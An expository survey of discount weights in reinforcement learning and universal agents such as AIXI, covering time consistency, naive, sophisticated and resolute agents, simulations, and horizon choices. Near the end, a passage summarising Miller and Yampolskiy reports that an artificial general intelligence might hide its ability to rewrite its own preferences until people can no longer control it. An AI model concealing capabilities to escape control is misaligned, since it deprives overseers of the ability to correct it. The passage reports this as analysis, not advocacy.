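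This reply saves the conclusion at the cost of most of its content. Any fixed schedule w(t) can be turned into exponential discounting in the same way, because

w(t)·r = γ^t · (w(t)/γ^t)·r.

Any fixed schedule of positive weights w(t) can be treated as exponential discounting if the reward at time t is multiplied by w(t)/γ^t and the product is called the reward. Every agent with such a schedule then counts as an exponential discounter, and the norm rules out none of them. The only obstacle is the requirement that rewards be bounded. With w(t) = t^(−2) and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at time 200 would have to count as about 35,000, and the figure grows without limit at later times. So when rewards must be bounded, redefining them does not remove the choice between exponential weights and a slower schedule, and Steele's reply does not settle it.

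A further problem with the appeal to neutrality is that Sidgwick's view supports γ = 1, the undiscounted sum. He thought that one's feelings next year should matter as much as one's feelings in the next minute, but an agent with γ = ½ satisfies both of Callender's conditions while counting tomorrow half as much as today. Callender discusses a stricter neutrality that would require γ = 1, but the formula he gives for it compares only outcomes that arrive at the same time, so discounters satisfy it too. His example in the longer version, of a person who prefers a red car to a blue one even if the red car arrives a century later, does exclude discounting.

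### An unknown risk of ending

An agent can also have good reason to use non-exponential weights. Under the survival interpretation, an agent that faces a known, constant hazard rate λ survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and should discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an unknown λ. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender who has to estimate the risk that a debtor will default. An agent that doesn't know λ should average the chance of survival over the hazard rates it thinks possible.

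Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that the density is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). The expected survival weight is

∫₀^∞ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt),

which is the hyperbolic weight. An average of exponentials falls more and more slowly because the high hazards do their damage early. If the agent is still alive after a long time, the hazard is probably low, and a further delay costs little.

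Now suppose the agent has survived to time s. By Bayes' rule it multiplies its old density by the chance of surviving that long, e^(−λs), and rescales the result. It still has an exponential distribution, but the mean has fallen to κ/(1+κs). Its weight for a reward at a later time t is therefore

1 / (1 + κ(t−s)/(1+κs)) = (1+κs)/(1+κt).

This is the original weight 1/(1+κt) rescaled, so the agent is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. Its weights are hyperbolic in delay at every age, but it becomes less impatient as it survives, at exactly the rate that keeps its plans stable. With κ = 0.1 per day, it initially puts its chance of surviving the next ten days at 1/2. After 90 days, it puts its chance of surviving another ten at 10/11.

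An agent that went back to its original beliefs every morning would apply the same hyperbolic weights to delays for its whole life, and it would reverse its plans. Its mistake would be to ignore the evidence of its own survival. An unknown hazard can therefore explain people's hyperbolic choices on a single day, but not why someone waits 30 days without mishap and then refuses to wait one more.

The exponential prior has the same drawback as plain hyperbolic weights, which is that the total weight is infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, avoid this by using the wider family of gamma distributions, which gives the weights 1/(1 + t/β)^α, with α above 1. When α = 1, the gamma distribution is the exponential prior, and the agent gives hazards close to zero enough probability that its expected lifetime is infinite, even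 though it is certain to die eventually.

A defender of exponential discounting can correctly say that this agent discounts for risk and not for time. We could describe the same agent as giving every reward the weight 1 in an environment that may end. But the norm then applies only to discounting that remains after we account for every risk, and this agent has none. If we count the probability of survival as part of the weights, as reinforcement learning researchers often do when they explain γ, a rational agent can have weights that are not exponential.

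### Preference axioms in reinforcement learning

Koopmans left out chance events, which are central to reinforcement learning. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, includes them by starting from preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a state together with the policy that the agent will follow from there. Pitis assumes that these preferences do not depend on the time or on anything in the past that the state leaves out. Four of his seven axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory, under which an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. The other three concern planning:

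- The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from a given state.
- It ranks two continuations in the same way just before an action and just after it, while the result of the action is still unknown.
- If it follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The second of these is a form of time consistency, and the discount factor comes from it. Fix a state s and an action a. The utility of taking a and then following a policy Π must rank policies in the same way as the expected utility of following Π from the next state. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Call the constant R(s, a) and the factor Γ(s, a). Then

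U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation with a discount factor that may depend on the state and the action. Nothing in the axioms makes the factor equal for different pairs. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the later future eventually counts for less and less.

Pitis illustrates the difference with a walker on a cliff who can follow a high, middle or low path forever, or jump down from one to another. He assigns utilities of 50, 0 and 100 to staying on the three paths, and further utilities to routes with jumps. These utilities satisfy the axioms, but no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them if each state and action has a single reward. With γ = 0.9, rewards that match the utilities of the best routes give staying on two of the paths utilities of −30 and −20, which puts those two in the wrong order.

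A fixed γ can still describe how a perfect agent behaves. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that preserve the optimal policy and its value, so the mistakes affect only the ranking of worse policies. But the construction sets each reward equal to U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally. A designer must therefore know the environment and the best way to act in it before writing down the rewards, so the construction is little help in designing an agent for unknown environments.

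The varying factor also covers fixed schedules. If the state includes the date t, then Γ = (t/(t+1))^β gives the power schedule. The factor rises towards 1 in a similar way for an agent that survives and updates its beliefs about a hazard.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar formula from preferences over finite histories. They first show how little the four expected-utility axioms say about discounting. If rewards may depend on the whole history, one can define each reward as the increase in utility that the latest step brings, and add up the rewards with no discount at all. A discount factor becomes necessary only when the reward has to depend on the latest step alone. (The four axioms are not beyond dispute either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises them for excluding goals that an agent cannot compare or trade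 off against each other.)

Their additional axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns what happens to a preference when the same step comes before both options. Let A and B be two histories, and let t·A be A preceded by a step t, where t now stands for one observation and action. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

For example, if A is better than B by 6 units and γ(t) = ½, then t·A is better than t·B by 3. Bowling and colleagues state the condition purely as indifference between gambles, so it does not presuppose a utility function. They prove that this condition and the other four axioms all hold exactly when utility has the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Again, γ(t) can differ from step to step.

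A constant γ needs one more assumption, which we can also write as an indifference. For any two steps t and t′ and any histories A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these gambles:

- an even chance of t·A or t′·B;
- an even chance of t·B or t′·A.

The rewards for t and t′ are the same in both gambles, so they cancel, and the difference in expected utility is ½(γ(t) − γ(t′))(u(A) − u(B)). If the agent prefers A to B, it can be indifferent between the gambles only if γ(t) = γ(t′). The assumption is weaker than the additivity axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which requires the same indifference even when the two openings differ in length. That axiom forces γ to equal 1, which gives the undiscounted sum of rewards.

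The assumption is reasonable if every step takes the same time and discounting reflects only time. It fails if one step is an hour and another a week, since the longer step should reduce later values by more. It also fails if t is a quiet night at home, t′ is a dangerous mountain crossing, and the discount factor includes the risk of death. The agent would then prefer that the better history follow the quiet night. Dividing time into equal steps and modelling the danger as part of the environment, instead of the discount factor, restores a constant γ and is often convenient. But an agent that instead discounts by different positive factors after different steps still never reverses a plan, so time consistency gives it no reason to adopt a constant γ.

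## How agents behave when their discount weights are inconsistent

An agent's loss from inconsistent weights depends on the environment and on whether the agent foresees that it will change its plans. The gym member in the earlier example loses only a membership fee, but Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent loses all the reward it could have earned.

### An agent that waits forever

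At every step the agent can stop or wait. If it stops at step k, it receives a single reward of k/(k+1), so the possible rewards are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. Waiting gives no reward, and an agent that never stops gets zero.

Suppose the agent uses moving lookahead with H = 2, so that only the present step and the next one count. At step 1 it can have ½ now or ⅔ at step 2, so it waits, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 the reward of ¾ at step 3 has come into view, so it waits again. At step k, the gain from waiting one more step is

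(k+1)/(k+2) − k/(k+1) = 1/((k+1)(k+2)),

which is always positive. The agent therefore waits at every step, always planning to stop at the next one, and ends with nothing. A longer window does not help. With H = 100 the agent always plans to stop 99 steps from now.

An exponential discounter waits at step k only if γ(k+1)/(k+2) is more than k/(k+1), which means γ > 1 − 1/(k+1)². This bound rises towards 1 as k grows, so for any γ below 1 the agent eventually stops. With γ = 0.95 it stops at step 4 and receives 0.8. With γ = 0.999 it stops at step 31 and receives about 0.97.

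The moving-lookahead agent fails because it gives equal weight to every reward within its window. Inconsistent weights alone do not cause this failure. An agent with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.01n), where n is the delay, also has inconsistent weights, but it plans at step 1 to stop at step 10, and it does. It always weights the next step about 1% less than the present one, and by step 10 waiting would raise the reward by less than 1%. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth have the same weights as the moving-lookahead agent but rarely seem to fail in this way, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

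### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Once an agent's preferences change over time, it is no longer obvious what "optimal" means. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

- A *naive* agent makes the best plan by its present weights, takes the first action, and plans afresh at the next step. It does not foresee that the new plan may differ from the old one.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best present action given that prediction.
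- A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that was best by its first weights.

A naive gym member buys a membership but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated one knows she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't buy it. A resolute one buys it and exercises. Under exponential discounting, the three definitions give the same policies.

The resolute agent in effect weights rewards by their date instead of their delay, so it needs to know the date. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent with the weights 1/(1+n) can take a reward of 2 at once or a reward of 3 one step later. At the start, it takes the 2, because the 3 is worth only 3/2. If it reaches the same choice two steps later, a resolute agent waits for the 3, because under its original weights the 2 is worth 2/3 and the 3 is worth 3/4. Naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 in both cases.

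An agent that foresees a change of mind may try to bind itself. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants to play video games today and clean his room tomorrow. If he is naive, he makes the same plan every day and the room stays dirty. If he is sophisticated, he might clean half of it today, or promise his roommate $1,000 if he fails to clean it tomorrow.

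### A game against later selves

If an agent cannot commit to its future actions, its later selves are like other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player per time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own discount weights.

In their example, the agent at step 1 gives the weights 2, 1 and 2 to the first three rewards. At step 2 it gives the weights 3 and 1 to the second and third. (The numbers exceed 1 only for convenience.) At step 1 the agent can go down, which yields the rewards 4, 0, 0, or go right. If it goes right, it chooses at step 2 between the sequences 1, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 3. By the first weights the three sequences are worth

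- 4, 0, 0: 2 × 4 = 8
- 1, 3, 0: 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- 1, 1, 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9.

A naive agent goes right, expecting 9. At step 2, however, it values a reward of 3 now at 9 and a reward of 1 now followed by 3 at 6, so it takes the 3 and ends with 5. A sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last decision, sees that going right leads to 5, and goes down for 8. This method, called *backward induction*, produces a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is a policy where, after any history, no player can do better according to its own weights by changing only its own action.

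Backward induction starts from the last decision, but an agent with an endless life has no last decision. By Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 18, an equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the weighted reward still to come tends to zero. The proof first sets all rewards after step n to zero. This effectively ends the game at step n, so backward induction gives an equilibrium for each n. Since there are only finitely many ways to act in the first few steps, infinitely many of these equilibria must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. The actions on which they agree form a policy for the endless game. If some player could gain by departing from this policy, that player could also gain in a shortened game with n large enough, because the rewards after n count for almost nothing. This is impossible,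 because the policies in the shortened games are equilibria.

The delay environment illustrates both the proof and a weakness of the solution. If we remove all rewards after step n for the agent with H = 2, the player at step n stops because it has nothing to wait for. The player at step n−1 therefore waits. The player at step n−2 cannot see as far as step n, so it stops, and the pattern continues back to the start. The players at even steps stop if n is even, and those at odd steps stop if n is odd. These two patterns are the only deterministic equilibria of the endless game. The agent stops at step 2 and receives ⅔ under the even pattern, but stops at step 1 and receives ½ under the odd one.

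Lattimore and Hutter, who give this as their Example 19, suggest that the first player should choose the better equilibrium, since it moves first. But waiting at step 1 is right only if the player at step 2 will stop, and that player will stop only if it expects the player at step 3 to wait. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine these expectations. A compromise in which every player stops with probability ½ fails too, because each would do better to stop for certain than to wait for a half chance of a slightly larger reward. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as a further reason to use consistent weights. The sophisticated agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change at every later age.

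Foresight can make an agent worse off. Suppose an agent with the weights 1/(1+n) may accept one of four rewards: 0.18 at step 1, 0.32 at step 2, 0.6 at step 3 or 1 at step 4. At step 3 it will accept 0.6, because the 1 is then worth only 0.5. A sophisticated agent foresees this at step 2 and accepts 0.32, because 0.6 a step later is worth only 0.3. At step 1 it foresees that it would accept 0.32 at step 2, which is worth only 0.16 at step 1, so it accepts 0.18. A naive agent expects to wait for the 1, so it passes up the rewards at steps 1 and 2 and then accepts 0.6 at step 3.

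The table gives the result of each example, valued by the agent's first weights.

| Example | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym membership | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delay environment, H = 2 | 0 | ½ or ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Lattimore and Hutter's three sequences | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Four rewards | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A resolute agent never does worse than the others when judged by its initial discount weights, because it follows the plan that maximises reward under those weights. It may do badly when judged by its later weights.

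Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent does not simply maximise discounted reward with some other list of weights. If the middle sequence in the three-sequence example is 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 3, 0, the agent prefers at step 2 to continue to the last reward of 3. It can therefore safely go right at step 1, and it ends with 1, 1, 3. In the original example it chose 4, 0, 0, although 1, 1, 3 was also available. No single list of weights can strictly favour 4, 0, 0 in one case and 1, 1, 3 in the other.

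### How much a nearly consistent agent can lose

In practice an agent's weights may be inconsistent only because a computer rounds them or because planning has to stop somewhere. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 limits the loss of a naive agent in such cases. The loss is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both by the weights of age 1. Let D(j, k) be the total absolute difference between the weights of ages j and k, added up over all times from the later of the two ages onwards. Then

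loss ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t),

where t is the first time at which the best plan has an expected remaining value of at most ε.

The reason is easiest to see for a single change of weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected rewards of two plans differ by at most 1 at any step. If the new weights differ from the old by a total of D, the difference in value between the two plans changes by at most D. Judged by the old weights, a plan that is best under the new weights is therefore at most D worse than the best plan. The theorem's bound is the sum of such differences up to the point where so little value remains that later mistakes hardly matter.

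Rescaling the weights changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour. Exponential weights written as γ^(t−k) change at every age, which makes D large, but D is zero when they are written as γ^t, because then they never change. To get a useful bound, one should therefore first write the weights in terms of calendar time t rather than the delay t−k.

For rounding errors, the bound is small. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If rounding changes each list of weights by at most one millionth in total, every D is at most two millionths. Only 0.0002 of the weight is left after about 850 steps, so the loss is below 0.002, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

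If the agent uses the same weights but plans only H steps ahead, each step brings one new weight into the window, and this weight is small when H is large. The sum in the theorem is less than 2γ^H, which is below 0.0001 when H = 1,000. When H = 100, the exact sum is about 0.46, so the theorem guarantees very little. For plain moving lookahead with H = 2, where a weight jumps from 0 to 1 at every step, the sum is 4. No plan is worth more than 2 under the first weights, so the theorem guarantees nothing, as expected from the delay environment.

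Many small changes in discount weights can add up to a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives weight δ to every later reward before time t and no weight to the present one. It can start a stream of rewards slightly below 1 at any step, and the stream is slightly better the later it starts. Because the agent ignores the present reward, it keeps postponing until it can collect only one. Its loss is close to (t−2)δ, while the bound is about tδ, so no bound of this form can be much tighter.

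### Simulations of procrastination

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several kinds of discount weights on a simulated agent that knew its environment. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start of a chain, or move one place along the chain for no reward. The sixth move in a row paid 1,000. Always moving along the chain earned 33,000 in total, and always taking the small reward earned 792. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, or seven for the power schedule. An action counted as inconsistent if the agent had planned a different action for that step one step earlier.

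With exponential weights, the agent never acted inconsistently. It took only small rewards when γ was 0.4 or lower, switched erratically between small and large rewards at 0.5, and always went for the large reward at 0.6 or higher. With a power schedule, t^(−1.01), it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally went only for the large reward. It earned 15,412 and also showed no inconsistency.

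Lamont and colleagues tested an agent with hyperbolic weights at eleven values of κ between 1 and 3. At κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then make the six moves to the large one, so it never started moving toward the large reward. At the other ten values its plans were stable. This fits the theory, since inconsistent weights cause a reversal only when the options are close enough in value.

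The reported values of κ do not fit the published formula 1/(1 + κn). At κ = 1.8, an agent that sets off at once values the large reward at 1000/10 = 100. If it takes a small reward first, it gets 4 + 1000/11.8 ≈ 89, so it should set off at once. Procrastination needs a κ of about 9 under the formula, where the two options are worth 21.7 and 22.2. The paper also reports that agents with a larger κ were more far-sighted, although a larger κ makes the weights fall faster. The power schedule has a similar problem, since its weights make 1,000 at step 6 worth about 164 at step 1, far more than the small reward. Errors in the sampled planning or a difference between the code and the formulas might explain these mismatches. The simulations show that a working planner can procrastinate forever, but they are not good evidence about which weights cause it.

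### A learner that keeps its first weights

The 2026 paper *Decoupling Time and Risk* presents a learning method for resolute agents that handles both general discounting and risk aversion. A risk-averse agent may need to know how much it has already earned before it decides how much risk to take, so the method adds a running total of past rewards to the state, along with the time. It divides this total by the current discount weight to put it on the same scale as future rewards. If the final step is known, backward induction on this larger state finds the policy that is best under the agent's initial discount weights and attitude to risk.

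For large problems, the 2026 method approximates hyperbolic weights with a mixture of ten exponential ones. The learner estimates future rewards separately for each discount factor and combines the estimates. A 2019 method by William Fedus and colleagues combines them in the same proportions at every step, so the agent restarts its list of weights each time, much as a naive agent does. The 2026 method multiplies the proportion for each factor γᵢ by γᵢ^t at time t, then rescales the proportions. An agent with an unknown risk of dying makes the same adjustment when it takes its survival so far into account. In both cases, the larger discount factors gain influence over time.

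*Decoupling Time and Risk* compares the two methods without risk aversion on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The resolute learner scored higher in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. But it also received the time as an input, which the older learner did not. When the older learner received the time too, the resolute learner scored higher in 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.73% and a median of 8.02%. Access to the time therefore seems to account for much of the original difference.

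It is less clear that consistency explains the rest. The resolute learner also beat a learner with γ = 0.99 in 40 games, by a median of 51.3%, even though exponential discounting is also consistent. The scores are based on game rewards, not the hyperbolic value the learner was trying to maximise. The resolute learner becomes more patient as a game goes on, so it may have scored higher because it looked further ahead.

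### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does, and the result depends on whether we assume the agent is naive or sophisticated. If someone declines a gym membership and we assume she is naive, we will conclude that exercising isn't worth the trouble by her present weights. If we assume she is sophisticated, it is also possible that she wants very much to exercise but expects that she wouldn't go.

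Skalse and Abate study how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward function from unlimited data on its behaviour. They assume that the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones, so the observer can infer how much more it values one action than another in each state. They prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, the observer can learn only these differences, and so cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same ones.

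Rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour can be unreliable when used with other discount weights. Suppose an agent can quit for 0, or continue and receive x now and y at the next step. It gives the next step half the weight of the present one, so its behaviour depends only on x + y/2. The pairs x = −1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = −3 both give ½, so observing the agent in this environment cannot distinguish them. But with γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 1.7 for the first pair and −0.7 for the second. An adviser relying on these observations therefore could not tell the agent whether a more patient person would continue.

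Suppose the observed agent's discount weights and the new weights differ in their first one-step ratio. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where all runs have a limited length, every reward function then has a counterpart that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the new weights. The result covers behaviour in a single environment, so observing the same agent in several might rule out some of the candidate reward functions.

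Choices about money can mislead an observer for another reason. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i will discount future money exponentially, with the factor 1/(1+i). If it wants cash today, it can choose the larger later payment and borrow against it. Its choices then reveal the interest rate, not how it weights its own future rewards.

### Whether an artificial agent would have such weights

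Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could well have inconsistent preferences. Its designers might choose them without seeing the consequences, or the machine might learn them from people, who often have them. If its preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would "almost certainly" be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This last argument is weak without some account of which preferences are likely to emerge, because most discounting rules could be inconsistent and training or programming could still rarely produce them. More ordinarily, a limit on how far ahead the machine plans would make it inconsistent by giving it a moving lookahead, even if nobody intended one.

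They also say that such a machine need not be irrational. In economics, a rational agent has complete and transitive preferences and acts on them, and an agent can do this at every moment and still disagree with its later self. But it would have a reason to prevent the disagreement, because the choices its later self will make are mistakes by its present preferences.

A machine that could rewrite its own preferences might make itself resolute. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent with the weights 1/(1+t), where t is the delay, could change them to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. The weight of a reward then depends only on t+m, the time between the change and the reward, so the agent no longer revises its plans.

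Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why a machine might nevertheless leave its preferences as they are, at least for a time:

- Its designers may have prevented it from changing them.
- It may dislike such changes in themselves.
- It may be able to bind its later self by other means.
- It may want to hide its ability to change itself until people can no longer control it.
- Even a very short delay may cost it resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps putting more of them out of reach.
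- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, since clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at very high speed.

Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent can also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information, so that it has to rely on the earlier self's judgment. This works only if the earlier self can foresee the situations that will arise, and it makes mistakes more likely in situations the earlier self did not foresee. They therefore advise designers who can choose a machine's preferences to choose consistent ones.

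## The finite horizon of a universal agent and the ways to remove it

A designer who wants time-consistent preferences can still choose among many sequences of discount weights. The best-known form of AIXI has no discount weights. It adds up rewards over a lifetime of m steps, so the designer has to choose m instead of a discount factor.

### AIXI's action rule

Write aₜ for the agent's action at step t, and eₜ for the *percept* that follows, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for the action at step k as

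aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ).

The maxima run over the actions aₖ, aₖ₊₁, …, aₘ and the sums over the percepts eₖ, eₖ₊₁, …, eₘ. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

One evaluates the formula from right to left, as in backward induction. For every history that could precede step m, one finds the action with the highest expected reward at that step. At step m−1, one finds the action with the highest expected total reward, given the best continuation, and so on back to step k. Maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. For example, if the agent sees a fair coin land at step 1 and earns 1 for naming the result at step 2, the alternating formula gives a value of 1. If both maxima came before both sums, the agent would have to fix its answer before seeing the coin, and the value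 would be ½.

The bracket gives every reward up to step m the same weight. Hutter notes that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play chess badly, because the reward for winning comes at the end of the game.

The last factor, ξ, is the agent's probability for the percepts. It comes from the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum covers every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives a₁…aₘ as input, and ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each program represents one possible environment. A program of 10 bits gets eight times the weight of a program of 13 bits. When a percept contradicts a program's output, that program drops out of the sum, and this is all the learning that AIXI does. If the true environment is computable, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it actually lives through. They need not become accurate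 for actions it never tries.

Suppose that only these two programs still fit the history, although in reality infinitely many always do. The agent must go left or right and cannot turn back. Under the 10-bit program, going left earns a single reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. Under the 13-bit program, going left earns nothing and going right earns 1 at every remaining step. With n steps remaining, the expected reward is 8/9 for going left and n/9 for going right. AIXI therefore goes left with 5 steps remaining and right with 100, on the same evidence.

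### Why no single lifetime will do

Hutter describes AIXI as "parameter-free", but he calls the choice of horizon "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other spends 80 steps exploring, at an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps they are 900 and 936. The totals are equal at step 640, so which agent is better depends on whether the horizon falls before or after that step.

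No finite horizon m is long enough for every environment. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of ½ at every step and a training period of N steps with no reward, followed by a reward of 1 at every step. Training gives more total reward only if the agent has more than 2N steps left. For any m, there are environments of this kind with N > m/2, in which the agent rejects training that an agent with a long enough horizon would choose.

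In some environments the choice of horizon hardly matters. If the agent predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, and its predictions do not affect the sequence, maximising the next reward also maximises the total. If the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, any lookahead at least as long as an episode leads to the same actions. But a universal agent cannot assume it is in such an environment.

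### Lifetimes and lookaheads

If the agent really will live for m steps, the rule does not need to change. It is time-consistent, and the value always exists because it is a finite sum of bounded rewards.

When nobody knows the lifetime, one can choose an enormous m that is easy to describe. Hutter mentions 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits, and is unsure whether the exact choice would matter. It could matter in the training environment, where the agent would accept any training period shorter than half of m and might train for longer than any machine will run.

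Hutter also lets the last step in the plan depend on the agent's age. If the agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, the value exists, but the agent is time-inconsistent and waits forever in the delay environment of the previous section. Alternatively, an agent of age k can plan βk steps ahead, for some constant β. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years, which corresponds to β = 1. This rule has no fixed time scale, but the choice of β is arbitrary.

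He treats this growing lookahead as qualitatively the same as a schedule whose weights fall as a power of calendar time. Both look about equally far ahead, but only the power schedule is time-consistent, because it gives each time step's reward a weight that stays fixed throughout the agent's life. The growing lookahead raises the weights of later rewards from 0 to 1 as the agent ages, which makes it time-inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. Once the lookahead covers at least two steps, an agent still waiting in the delay environment will wait forever.

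### Letting the lifetime go to infinity

One could remove the horizon m by letting it grow without limit. The total reward may then be infinite, but Hutter shows how to define an action still. For a given history, AIXI's action can vary with m, but because there are finitely many actions, at least one recurs for arbitrarily large m. The infinite-lifetime agent takes that action, or the first in some fixed order if several recur.

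If only one action recurs at each history, the agent follows the limiting policy and is time-consistent, because the agent with lifetime m is consistent for every m. If several actions recur, the fixed order is arbitrary, and successive actions may belong to plans for very different lifetimes.

The limit is harmless for independent episodes of limited length, because the actions stop changing once m is past the end of the current episode. Hutter conjectures that it also gives correct behaviour in a much wider class of environments, but he gives an example of an environment where the infinite-lifetime agent earns no reward.

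The left-or-right choice shows how extreme the resulting preferences are. With the 13-bit program, going right is better once more than 8 steps remain. If that program were 100 bits longer, going right would be better only if more than about 10³¹ steps remained. In the limit, any program that predicts an endless stream of rewards outweighs a simpler one that predicts a single reward, however small the longer program's weight.

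### Environments with a bounded total reward

Discount weights keep the sum of rewards finite, and they also express a preference about timing. Legg and Hutter obtain both from the environment instead. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and define the value of a policy as the plain expected sum,

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

An admissible environment can give rewards of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on forever, but it cannot give the same positive reward at every step forever. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, which makes the same proposal, calls this bound on total reward natural for an artificial game like chess, whose designer can build it in. It also points out that reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. The bound can therefore be part of the agent's goal system and need not be a claim about the world.

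If rewards can be negative, an agent's value may be undefined even when each reward is bounded. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1 whatever the agent does, so the running total never converges. The paper therefore considers only environments in which every agent has a value, and requires that value to lie between −1 and 1.

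*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) objects that in practice we cannot know whether a program will keep its total reward within the bound of 1. The definition still works, since one can attach a counter to any program and cut off its rewards once they add up to 1. But a tester still wouldn't know when to stop, because an environment that has given 0.3 in total may give another 0.7 at the next step, in a million steps or never. With exponential discounting, the tester knows how much value could still come and can end a trial when the amount is negligible. The paper also rejects exponential discounting, however, because it gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has learned the most. It settles on undiscounted trials of fixed length, which reintroduce a known lifetime.

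A more serious difficulty is that a best policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter give a close variant of the delay environment, in which the agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. The total reward is always below 1, so the environment is admissible, but without discounting it is always better to press one step later. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence, which only requires scoring the agents one tests. Defining AIXI also requires that some agent achieve the highest score, and bounding the total reward does not guarantee this. The stricter condition described at the start, under which the expected reward still to come tends to zero, excludes this environment.

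Where best policies exist, the agent is time-consistent, because every reward has weight 1 at every age. The arbitrary choice is now in the weights of the environments. How much late rewards matter depends on the length of the programs that give them, which in turn depends on the programming language. Leike proves that an unlucky choice of prior weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

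### Fixed schedules with a finite total

A common claim is that AIXI makes sense only for finite horizons. Hutter's 2007 text may encourage it, since it assumes a finite m for the sake of simplicity. But his 2005 book already defines AIXI for an unlimited future, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the same definition with any list of non-negative weights w(1), w(2), … that has a finite total. Let Γ(t) be the sum of the weights from time t onwards. In an environment that never ends, the value at time t is the expected value of

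(w(t)rₜ + w(t+1)rₜ₊₁ + w(t+2)rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γ(t).

Dividing by Γ(t) keeps the value between 0 and 1. A lifetime of m steps is a special case.

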